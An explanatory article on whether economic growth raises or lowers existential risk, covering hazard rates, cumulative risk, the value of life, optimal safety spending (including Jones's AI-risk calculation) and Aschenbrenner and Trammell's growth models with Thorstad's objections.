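# How economic growth affects the level of existential risk

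## What would it mean for growth to raise or lower existential risk?

Existential risk is the danger that humanity dies out, or that human welfare collapses completely and permanently. Economic growth is the rise over time in what people can produce and consume, and in the long run it comes mainly from new technology. Technology has also given humanity the means to destroy itself, through nuclear weapons and perhaps through engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Economists and philosophers therefore ask whether faster growth makes such a catastrophe more or less likely.

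Economic growth could raise existential risk or lower it. More technology means more ways for things to go wrong. Environmentalists have made similar arguments since at least the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth, and the people who called for a pause in AI development in 2023 had a similar worry. But growth also provides protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that vaccines make humanity less vulnerable to plagues and that advances in game theory may make it less vulnerable to nuclear war. Growth may also reduce risk indirectly, because people who already live well may be willing to give up more for safety.

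Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in July 2025, asked in the *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, "How will the risk of human extinction evolve over time?", and whether one should expect it to fall "as economic growth leads to increasing investments in safety". They also asked how growth models could weigh the long-term benefits of growth against the catastrophic risks of new technology. The institute's *Economics Research Agenda* of November 2024 again lists the impact of growth on global catastrophic risks as a research topic. These risks are a wider class that includes any threat able to kill a tenth of the world's population.

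### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

"Risk" here can mean two quantities. One is the hazard rate δ, the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Growth models include only man-made catastrophes in δ. Natural ones seem to be much rarer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year.

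The other quantity is the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens. To get from the first to the second, divide the future into very short stretches of time. The chance of getting through a stretch of length *dt* is 1 − δ*dt*. Humanity survives only if it gets through every stretch, so these chances multiply, and the product of very many factors just below one is an exponential. Write *X* for cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time. The survival probability, the chance that no man-made existential catastrophe ever happens, is then

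$$S_\infty = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta_t \, dt.$$

Cumulative risk can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. When it is small, it is close to the chance of catastrophe. A cumulative risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, a cumulative risk of 5 leaves less than 1%, and an infinite cumulative risk leaves none.

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year, roughly the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present day, following Stern's 2007 work on climate change. Over 1,000 years the hazard adds up to 1, so humanity has a 37% chance of lasting that long. Over 10,000 years it adds up to 10, and the chance is about one in 22,000. Over all time the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. With a smaller constant hazard, the chance would fall more slowly but still approach zero.

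If the hazard instead starts at the same 0.1% but falls by 1% a year, its sum over all future years is finite and equals 0.001 divided by 0.01, or 0.1. The probability of surviving forever is then e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%. The two worlds are equally dangerous in the first year, so nobody living then could tell them apart by looking at the current hazard.

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly hazard falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, halves after 100 years, and is down to a third of its starting level after 200 years and a quarter after 300. If it keeps shrinking towards zero in this way, humanity has a 40% chance of lasting a million years. But the sum of the yearly hazards still grows without limit, though very slowly, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

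Next year's hazard and the chance of ever having a catastrophe can move in opposite directions, because survival depends on the whole path of the hazard. Take the world with a 90% chance of survival, and suppose that some change doubles its present hazard to 0.2% but makes the hazard fall by 4% a year instead of 1%. People face more danger each year for the first 23 years, but cumulative risk drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance of survival rises to 95%. Conversely, a policy that immediately halved the hazard to 0.05% but then held it there forever would make each year safer for decades, while reducing the chance of survival from 90% to zero.

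Some philosophers doubt that cumulative risk deserves so much attention. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that focusing on it instead of risk per period is one of the errors that inflate estimates of what risk reduction is worth. In the constant-hazard world, removing a whole year's hazard would spare the people alive that year a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but the long-run chance of survival would still be zero. Cumulative risk is still the right measure for asking whether growth changes the odds that humanity lasts, but it is a poor measure of other things people might want from safety, including their own survival.

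### What "faster growth" can mean

Claims about faster growth also run together several different changes. Take a world in which technology advances by 2% a year.

Suppose technology advances by 4% a year for ten years, instead of its usual 2%, and then returns to 2%. After those ten years, the world has the technology it would otherwise have had after twenty. In a lasting acceleration like this one, the world moves faster through a range of technology levels, and no later slowdown cancels the gain. It still passes through every stage, dangerous or safe, but reaches each later stage ten years sooner.

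A temporary boom that is later reversed begins in the same way. Technology advances by 4% a year for ten years, then stands still for ten, and by year twenty the world is back on its old path. The only difference is that people spent some years with more advanced technology than they would otherwise have had. Whether this raised or lowered cumulative risk depends on whether that technology was, on balance, more or less dangerous. So we can learn little about a lasting acceleration from evidence about a short boom.

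If growth rises to 4% and stays there, the lead keeps widening. The world reaches in year 50 what it would have reached in year 100, and in year 100 what it would have reached in year 200. Because permanently higher growth compresses the whole future hazard path, it can sometimes make an infinite cumulative risk finite, which an acceleration that eventually ends cannot do.

In all three changes, technologies are assumed to advance together. But governments and funders can often push some technologies and hold back others, which is called differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this could be quite valuable if AI will soon transform the world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more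 than speeding up or slowing down all research would. Their results on acceleration apply to technology as a whole, so they do not show that it is safe to speed up any one dangerous technology, such as pathogen engineering.

Stagnation is the opposite extreme, in which technology permanently stops advancing. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a revision of the earlier paper, argues that stagnation is safe only if no risky technology already exists, although people often treat it as the safe option when judging the dangers of growth. A world that stagnated today would still have nuclear weapons, and if nothing else reduced the danger from them, it would face the constant hazard of the first example.

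### State risk, transition risk and the time of perils

Whether stopping helps therefore depends on where the danger comes from. State risk lasts for as long as a dangerous technology exists. A nuclear arsenal, for example, carries some chance of war each year, even if nobody invents anything new. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology. In slides for a January conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of a frontier virology laboratory, where the experiment itself is dangerous.

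Time affects state risk and transition risk differently. Suppose an arsenal adds 0.1% a year to the hazard until some later advance makes it harmless. If the advance takes 50 years, the arsenal contributes 0.05 to cumulative risk; if it takes 25, the arsenal contributes half as much. An experiment with a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending civilisation contributes about 0.01 whether scientists run it this decade or the next, and they can avoid that risk only by never running it. Stagnation is therefore fatal in the long run if all risk is state risk, but safe if all risk is transition risk. Many real technologies carry both. Making a dangerous virus in a laboratory is a transition risk, and once the laboratory has published the method, the continued existence of that knowledge is a state risk.

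Neither kind of risk has to stay at today's level, and much of the case for working on existential risk rests on the hope that it will fall. The time of perils hypothesis says that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the best-known version of this idea in the 1990s. In his account, a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit its use of that power and survives, or perishes. The philosopher Derek Parfit stressed how much the outcome matters to anyone who cares about the distant future, since a short dangerous period would decide whether a very long and possibly much better one ever happens.

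The world with the falling hazard is a mild version of a time of perils. About 63% of the risk it will ever face comes in the first hundred years, so a generation that made that century safer would permanently improve humanity's prospects, which no generation can do in the constant-hazard world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if the hazard rate is high today, a long future is possible only if we are living in a time of perils. That is a reason to hope the hypothesis is true, but not evidence that it is. They concede, citing Thorstad, that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and that expecting a reversal may seem naive to anyone who thinks technology has so far made the world more dangerous.

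Aschenbrenner (2020) proposed in *Existential risk and growth* that humanity may have become advanced enough to threaten its own permanent destruction before becoming rich enough to be willing to pay for sufficient safety. If so, further growth could make humanity willing to pay for it, and in his model it does under moderate assumptions.

### The planner, the discount rate and γ

To examine that reason, economists need to model how much a society would give up for safety. They usually imagine a planner, a single decision-maker who divides society's resources between consumption and safety. Safety spending here means everything people forgo to lower the hazard rate. It includes budgets for pandemic detection and arms control, but also the goods people would have enjoyed if regulators had not banned a risky way of producing them.

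Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, S_t\, u(C_t)\, dt.$$

Here *u*(*C<sub>t</sub>*) is the welfare from consumption at time *t*, and *S<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that humanity survives to time *t*. The remaining factor contains the discount rate, ρ, which sets how much less the planner values later welfare. At 2% a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as a central estimate, welfare 35 years from now counts for half as much as welfare today, welfare a century away for about 14% as much, and welfare 500 years away for almost nothing.

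This planner is impatient and gives little weight to the distant future. She values survival because a catastrophe would destroy the welfare of the next few generations, and she will accept some existential risk if the consumption she gains is valuable enough. This assumption is deliberate, because if growth leads even an impatient planner to make the world safe, the conclusion does not depend on persuading anyone to care about people who will live thousands of years from now. It does depend on real governments behaving somewhat like the planner, which is a demanding assumption.

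The last ingredient is the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people grow richer. The models use the formula

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma},$$

with the logarithm of *C* taking its place when γ is exactly 1. Under this formula the benefit of one more unit of consumption is proportional to *C*<sup>−γ</sup>. Each time consumption doubles, an extra unit loses half its worth if γ is 1, and three quarters of its worth if γ is 2. The formula also sets welfare at zero when consumption equals 1, which marks the level at which life is no better than death.

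When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on welfare, however much people consume. With γ at 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the ceiling is 2. People who consume 100 times the death-equivalent level already have a welfare of 1.8. Multiplying their consumption by another hundred would add only 0.18, while in a catastrophe they would lose the whole 1.8. With γ at 0.5 there is no ceiling, and the same hundredfold rise would take welfare from 18 to 198. In that case, a planner for a very rich society could still find it worthwhile to risk survival for further growth.

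## Do societies spend more on safety as they grow richer?

Societies spend a larger share on health as they grow richer. The United States devoted 5.2% of its spending to health care in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000, and the share has risen in almost every other rich country. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that this is a sensible response to rising incomes, because people who already live comfortably gain more from an extra year of life than from a third car. It is much less certain that people treat protection against extinction in the same way.

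### What a year of life is worth

The argument turns on the value of life, meaning how much consumption people would give up for a better chance of surviving. Write welfare as *u*(*c*) = ū + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1−γ). This is the planner's utility function again, with a constant ū that sets how good life is compared with death. A year of life brings welfare *u*(*c*), and one more unit of consumption brings *u*′(*c*). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a life-year in units of consumption, and dividing again by *c* gives it in years of consumption:

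$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \bar u\,c^{\gamma-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth four years of consumption today. The second term is −2, so the first must be 6. If consumption quadruples, *c*<sup>0.5</sup> doubles, the first term becomes 12, and a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Each of those years has four times as much consumption as before, so the money value of a year of life has risen tenfold, while consumption has risen fourfold.

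With γ at 0.5, the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as people grow richer, and the value of a life-year settles at 1/(1−γ), or two years of consumption. After that, the money value of life grows only as fast as consumption, and people have no reason to give up a growing share of their income for safety. When γ is 1, the value of a life-year grows without limit relative to consumption, but slowly, with each doubling of consumption adding about 0.7 of a year's consumption.

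This result depends on death taking away everything, including the constant ū. In Martin and Pindyck's 2015 work on averting catastrophes, by contrast, a catastrophe destroys some fraction of consumption, and utility is a simple power of consumption. Doubling everyone's wealth then scales the cost of the disaster and the cost of preventing it by the same factor, so people will give up the same share of consumption to prevent it however rich they are.

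### From the value of life to health spending

In Hall and Jones's simplest model, a person lives *x* years and enjoys total welfare *x*·*u*(*c*). She divides her income between consumption, *c*, and health care, which lengthens her life. At the best split, the ratio of health spending to consumption equals the percentage by which 1% more health spending lengthens her life, divided by the percentage by which 1% more consumption raises her welfare.

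In the example with γ at 1.5, 1% more consumption at first raises welfare by 0.25%, but by only 0.1% once consumption has quadrupled. If 1% more health spending always lengthens life by 0.05%, the best ratio of health spending to consumption rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which takes health spending from a sixth of income to a third.

But medicine can have diminishing returns too. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would eventually stop rising. Hall and Jones therefore built a fuller model with separate death rates for each age group, and fitted it to American data. With γ at 2, the optimal health share passes 30% by 2050, and their other runs mostly give similar or higher figures. With γ at 1.01, the share slowly declines even though γ is above 1, because the returns to medicine shrink faster than the value of extra consumption.

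### Growth with two kinds of research

Hall and Jones took economic growth as given. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, final version 2016) examines what happens when society also chooses which technologies to invent. Its model economy has two sectors, one making consumption goods and the other making life-saving goods such as medicines, seat belts and pollution scrubbers. Each sector has its own workers and scientists. Jones gave the two sectors identical production functions so that any imbalance between them must come from what people want and how well safety goods work.

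Each person's mortality rate is *h*<sup>−β</sup>, where *h* is the amount of life-saving goods per person, so 1% more of these goods lowers mortality by about β%. If society kept fixed shares of its workers and scientists in each sector, both sectors would grow at the same rate, and mortality would fall towards zero.

The best policy usually shifts those shares over time. The amount of labour that should go to the life-saving sector depends on the number of deaths still to prevent, multiplied by the value of preventing each one. As the economy grows, mortality falls at a rate proportional to β, while the value of life relative to consumption rises at a rate proportional to γ − 1. Resources therefore move into safety only if γ is above 1 + β. The long-run outcomes are as follows.

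| Curvature γ | Value of life relative to consumption | Where workers and scientists move | Consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Levels off | Into consumption | As fast as feasible |
| Between 1 and 1 + β | Keeps rising | Into consumption | As fast as feasible |
| Exactly 1 + β | Keeps rising | Stable split | As fast as feasible |
| Above 1 + β | Keeps rising | Into safety | Slower than feasible |

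In the second row, people value their lives more and more, but the best policy devotes a shrinking share of resources to protecting them because so few deaths remain to prevent. Safety still improves. In the last row, consumption keeps growing, though more slowly than it could, and faster growth in the life-saving sector keeps total output growing at its maximum rate. Consumption growth stops only in a separate "Russian roulette" model in the same paper, where research itself can kill.

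When γ is above 1 + β, Jones finds that consumption in the long run grows at the feasible rate multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\beta(1+k)}{1+(\gamma-1)(1+k)},$$

where *k* is the feasible growth rate of income per person divided by the growth rate of population. With β at 0.25, γ at 1.5 and *k* at 1, this is 0.75, so an economy that could raise consumption by 2% a year would choose 1.5%. Across the values Jones considers plausible, the factor runs from 0.33 to 0.79 and averages 0.56.

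As an illustration rather than a forecast, Jones also simulated the path towards that long run. He chose parameters to match some features of the American economy, including a year of life being worth 3.5 years of consumption, which required a γ of about 2.7 and a β of about 0.6. In the simulated present, safety in the broad sense takes 36% of GDP and consumption grows by 1.6% a year. As the safety share approaches 100%, consumption growth eventually falls to 1.3%, although 3.2% would be feasible.

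### Is γ high enough?

The values of β and γ determine which row of the table describes the real world. American mortality fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007, while health spending rose by 4.1% a year. If health spending caused the whole decline, β would be about 0.29. It is probably lower, because people also smoked less and breathed cleaner air. So γ needs to be above roughly 1.3.

Many estimates are higher than that. Economists infer γ from how much people pay to avoid financial risk, how their working hours respond to wages, and how readily they postpone consumption when interest rates rise. Research on asset prices and labour supply often gives values above 1.5. The evidence on postponing consumption is more mixed, and Jones cites two studies that suggest γ is below 1.

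None of this evidence involves risks to life, so it bears on the value of life only if one fixed utility function governs both how people save and how much they fear death. Trammell doubts this in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. He points out that a person would probably be worse off with unlimited quantities of the goods on sale in London in 1500 than with a sufficient quantity of those on sale in 2025. New products can keep extra consumption valuable even as people grow richer. Some might raise the value of extra spending by more than they raise welfare, which would lower the value of life. Trammell accepts that growth has tended to increase concern for health and safety, but he sees no guarantee that it always will. He lists his own work with Aschenbrenner among the papers that assume it will.

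A more direct test is to see how the value of a statistical life changes with income. This value is the total amount a group of people will pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 1,000 people would each pay $2,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying, the value is $2 million. Many estimates come from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs.

Estimates of how fast the value of life rises with income conflict. Costa and Kahn, who applied one method to American data from 1940 to 1980, found that it rose roughly twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of about 2. Viscusi and Aldy, who compared many studies, found that a 1% higher income goes with a value of life only 0.5% to 0.6% higher. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, takes a range of 0.5% to 1% from the literature and derives a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8.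 If γ is that low, people would not give up a rising share of their income for safety, and the mechanism would fail.

Costa and Kahn's evidence is more relevant because it follows one country as it grew richer. But the series Trammell uses from their work covers only men aged 18 to 30 and ends in 1980. The case for a γ above 1.3 is reasonable but far from secure.

### What people actually buy

Trends in spending fit the theory better. All 16 rich countries that reported health spending for both 1971 and 2010 spent a larger share of GDP on it in 2010. Health's share of American research and development rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007, and the share of American patents that were for medical equipment and drugs rose from about 4% in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. Jones treats these figures as suggestive, because other factors could have raised health spending and, with it, health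 research. Health spending is also a poor measure of safety spending, since it includes cosmetic surgery and excludes fences around swimming pools.

There is also evidence against the theory. Within the United States, individuals' health spending rises proportionally less than their income. Hall and Jones reply that insurance hides the effect, because insured patients with very different incomes face similar choices. If they are right, the best support for the theory comes from national trends, which have many possible causes.

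Pollution offers another comparison. In Nancy Stokey's 1998 model, pollution makes people worse off, and when γ is above 1 they accept slower consumption growth for a cleaner environment. Pollution can then rise and later fall as a country grows richer, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. In the 1990s Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found this pattern for several local pollutants, including sulphur dioxide in city air, but David Stern later argued that the statistical evidence for a general curve was weak. World carbon dioxide emissions are also far higher now than in the 1990s.

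Existential risk is more like carbon emissions than sulphur pollution. Dirty city air harms the people who vote on how to clean it, and they can see whether a policy has worked. A country that cuts its carbon emissions shares the benefit with the whole world, much of it with people not yet born, and the same is true of reducing existential risk. Existential risk is also harder to learn about, because there are no past human extinctions from which to work out which precautions help. Evidence from health and pollution can therefore show that richer people want more safety, which is part of what the growth models need, but it cannot show that governments will protect against a shared and unfamiliar danger, or how much risk each dollar would remove. Decades of death records give a rough value of β for medicine, but no such records exist for extinction.

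### How much would be worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate the right level of safety spending. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

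In his model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of *T* years. If society spends a share *s* of GDP on safety in each of those years, the risk is

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right].$$

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets δ<sub>0</sub> at 1%, φ and ξ at one half, *T* at ten years, γ at 2, and the weight on future generations at zero.

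The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. This spending adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

Changing one assumption at a time changes the answer a good deal:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
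| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as much as the present one | 29.5 |

Larger changes to the assumptions can reduce the best share of GDP to spend on safety to zero. In the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending buys roughly three dollars' worth of expected life. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the initial risk were 0.1%, the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth, so society should spend nothing. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the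 runs, but it was zero in a third of them.

Those proportions depend on the ranges he chose. He had no data on how effective the spending would be, so he let it vary from almost no effect to nearly complete success. The calculation strongly supports large spending if it would work moderately well. It is weaker evidence about growth, because the high baseline figure comes mainly from the value Americans place on their lives today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis and do not appeal to the distant future.

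### What governments spend now

Actual spending appears to be far lower, though nobody has a good total. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent about $100 million a year on work aimed specifically at existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. His figure is old and excludes most of the cost of regulation, which a planner would count as safety spending. Spending in broader categories is much larger. Lashkari puts American spending on limiting climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, but most of that money addresses harms well short of extinction. He also notes that all American investment in AI is about 1% of GDP, a small fraction of what Jones's baseline would devote to making AI safe.

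The comparison is cleaner for asteroids, because the danger and the remedy are both fairly well understood. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that American planetary defence, which cost about $300 million in 2025, has halved the risk from devastating impacts. Over ten years, that lowers each American's chance of dying in one by about 12 in a million, or about 4,000 expected deaths averted across the population. At a generous estimate of $3 billion for the total cost, the government paid about $0.75 million per life saved. The corresponding figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million. Chevalier's estimate of the risk reduction is rough, but it would have to be ten times too high to close the gap.

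Chevalier suggests several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's method overstates what they would pay. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to tell whether their government is doing enough about a remote danger. Countries can also free-ride on each other's efforts, since any country that deflects an asteroid protects all the others.

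Her figures also allow a crude check on whether richer societies spend a larger share of their income on safety. Europe's GDP per person is about half of America's, and it spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence, so the two spend a similar share of income. Other countries spend almost nothing. This could be because protection from asteroids is a luxury that only rich countries choose to buy, or just as easily because the others are leaving the job to NASA.

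## Can faster growth lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens?

Growth creates dangers, but if γ is high enough, it also makes people willing to pay for protection. Which effect is larger over the whole future depends on how fast each one grows. Aschenbrenner modelled both effects in a 2019 draft of his paper, and he and Trammell later rebuilt the model around a different source of danger.

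### A race between consumption and safety

Aschenbrenner started from the two-sector economy of Jones's *Life and Growth* and replaced each person's mortality rate with a hazard rate for humanity as a whole:

$$\delta = k\,C^{\varepsilon}H^{-\beta}.$$

Here *C* is total consumption, *H* is the total output of safety goods, such as nuclear weapon locks and laboratory protection, and *k* is now a constant that sets the overall level of the hazard. Consuming 1% more raises the hazard by about ε%, and producing 1% more safety goods lowers it by about β%. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of Jones's amounts per person because the chance that an engineered virus escapes depends on how much hazardous biotechnology the world has, regardless of how many people share it.

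If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard falls by 7% when ε is 0.3 and β is 0.4, and rises by 7% when those values are swapped.

When ε is below β, growth alone lowers the hazard fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving, even if society never changes the share of its workers and scientists who work on safety.

When ε is above β, keeping a fixed share of people in safety work makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard grows with the economy. The share has to keep rising, and if γ is above 1, even an impatient planner will keep raising it, since the value of life rises faster than consumption. At first the shift is too slow to offset the growth of the economy, so the hazard rises, but later it falls towards zero. This path is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, the planner still moves people into safety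 work, but only fast enough to stop the hazard from rising, and a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain.

If ε is too far above β, catastrophe is certain whatever society does. Let *R* be the long-run growth rate of output per person divided by the growth rate of population, the ratio written *k* in Jones's formula. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year, nearly everyone works on safety, and consumption per person stays constant. Total consumption still grows by 1% a year, which adds ε% to the hazard. Safety output grows by (1 + *R*)%, which removes β(1 + *R*)%. The hazard keeps rising if ε/β is greater than 1 + *R*. Halting population growth would not help, because in this model technology, including safety technology, advances only while the population grows. Cutting consumption per person year after year could contain the hazard, but people would eventually consume so little that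 life would be worse than death.

### Which case is ours?

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably above β, but his evidence is weak. Over the past century output has grown many times over, and the man-made hazard arguably has too, while the share of output spent on existential safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If the hazard rose while safety's share did not fall, the formula implies that ε is above β. But he found no good data on safety spending, and nobody has measured the hazard. The hazard may also have risen more because of a few discoveries, such as nuclear fission, than because of any steady relationship with consumption.

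It is just as unclear whether ε is too far above β. Aschenbrenner takes a range of 0.5 to 2 for *R* from work by Jones and Romer, so catastrophe is certain if ε exceeds a threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 3 times β. Evidence that research is becoming much harder points to the lower end. He calls the case where catastrophe is certain "surprisingly possible", but sets it aside partly because no choice about growth would matter in it, which is a good reason to study the other cases but not evidence that they are more likely.

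The formula is also only one of many possible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which examines growth and existential risk under transformative AI, tries two more cautious versions. In one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, and in the other it has a fixed upper limit. Both still imply a serious risk of extinction.

### Thirty years of faster growth

Aschenbrenner simulated the case in which the hazard rises and then falls. He set γ at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, the discount rate at 2% and population growth at 1% a year. He chose the other parameters so that the simulated present has a hazard of about 0.1% a year and about 95% of workers making consumption goods. The hazard then keeps rising for centuries before it falls. Humanity's chance of long-run survival, counted from the present, is 19.3%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.65.

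In the model, doubling population growth to 2% for 30 years around the present leaves the population about a third larger for good. More people produce more ideas, so later generations are richer than they would have been. The hazard rises faster at first, and someone measuring it even hundreds of years later would conclude that faster growth had made the world more dangerous. But the richer society also moves resources into safety sooner, so the hazard peaks and declines sooner. The chance of long-run survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%, and cumulative risk falls by about 0.075, equivalent to skipping 75 years at today's hazard. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes the tradeoff as bigger annual risks in exchange for fewer years of risk.

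A boom that is later reversed lowers the chance of survival. When Aschenbrenner set population growth at 2% for 40 years and then at zero for 40, that chance fell by 0.17 percentage points, because people lived for a while with a larger and more dangerous economy but gained no lasting wealth that would have made them more careful. By the same logic, a slump followed by a full recovery slightly improves the odds. In his simulations, a slowdown does harm only if the economy never fully recovers, which qualifies the warning in his 2020 paper that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

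The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Aschenbrenner writes that he did not intend a formal calibration, because too little is known about many of the parameters. If the hazard were half as high at every date, the chance of survival would be 44% instead of 19.3%. He reports the same general pattern for other parameter values within the case he chose to simulate.

He also compared growth with patience, since philosophers who worry about the distant future usually argue for a lower discount rate. When γ is 1.5, doubling consumption raises people's concern for safety about as much as cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1.41%. The equivalent cut is to 1% when γ is 2, but only to 1.87% when γ is 1.1.

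### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that believing existential risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century is very dangerous, surviving this one gains humanity little, because a later century will probably bring the catastrophe anyway. A time of perils, in which risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives, would restore the case, so the case depends largely on whether there is reason to expect one. In *High risk, low reward*, he counts Aschenbrenner's model among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it works.

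His main objection is that the model makes consumption the source of danger. That suits climate change, where burning fuel does the damage, but people who think existential risk is high worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, where the danger grows with technological knowledge. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula would not obviously preserve the result. In Aschenbrenner's model, technology is an input to production in both sectors, and a proof about the effects of consumption need not hold for it.

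Safety research can also be dangerous. More workers with today's tools could not stop a large asteroid, so full protection would require new deflection technology. But technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, so Ord and others think the research would be a bad idea. If safety research on many dangers creates similar risks, moving scientists into the safety sector may not lower the hazard much. Thorstad also doubts that real societies would allocate their resources as well as the planner does.

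### Putting the danger in technology

In their December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made technology itself the source of danger:

$$\delta = k\,A^{a}x^{b}, \qquad C = Ax.$$

*A* is the level of technology, measured by the consumption it would allow if society took no precautions. The planner chooses *x*, the share of that potential consumption that people keep. The rest is safety spending.

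Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *a* is above zero, so each advance makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. They also assume that *b* is greater than both *a* and 1. In their example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If they instead hold consumption at its old level, *x* falls to one half and the hazard halves.

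This answers Thorstad's objection about consumption, since technology now raises the hazard directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model withstands his criticism. But his asteroid example still casts doubt on the assumption that *b* is greater than *a*. If precautions were too weak for *b* to exceed *a*, society could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero, and the speed of growth would make no difference.

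### Less time in danger

Faster growth lowers cumulative risk partly because the world spends less time at each level of technology. Suppose first that the hazard depends only on that level. Adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over years gives

$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\, dA,$$

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level *A*. Doubling the speed over some range halves the time spent there, and so halves the risk from that range. The risk from every later level stays the same. An acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk whenever cumulative risk is finite, even if it takes the world into a more dangerous stage sooner.

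This argument gives no reason to think that cumulative risk is finite. If technology only made the world more dangerous, a catastrophe would be certain however fast the economy grew. Policy is a reason to think cumulative risk is finite, because a richer planner gives up more consumption for safety.

Expecting faster growth can also make a planner more cautious before the growth arrives. She has a more valuable future to lose, so once she has begun to restrict risky technologies, she restricts them more tightly at each level of technology. Faster growth can therefore reduce cumulative risk by more than it would just by shortening the time spent at each level.

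### Why γ has to be above 1

The planner keeps all potential consumption while the world is poor. Once precautions become worthwhile, she adjusts *x* until a small percentage increase in consumption would add exactly as much welfare as the extra danger would destroy:

$$C^{1-\gamma} = b\,\delta\,v.$$

The left side is the welfare gained per unit of proportional increase in consumption. On the right, *v* is the discounted value of humanity's future, which a catastrophe would wipe out. Rearranging gives δ = *C*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(*bv*). Because consumption keeps growing in the long run, what happens to the hazard depends on γ.

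| Curvature γ | Value of the future, *v* | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows in step with *C*<sup>1−γ</sup> | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Grows by a steady amount each year | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Zero |
| Above 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Falls by a steady percentage each year | Above zero |

With γ at 1.5, welfare at any moment is at most 2, so at a 2% discount rate the value of the whole future, *v*, is at most 100. As *v* approaches 100, continued growth in consumption lowers the hazard. With γ at exactly 1, the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly for its sum over time to be finite, so a catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1.

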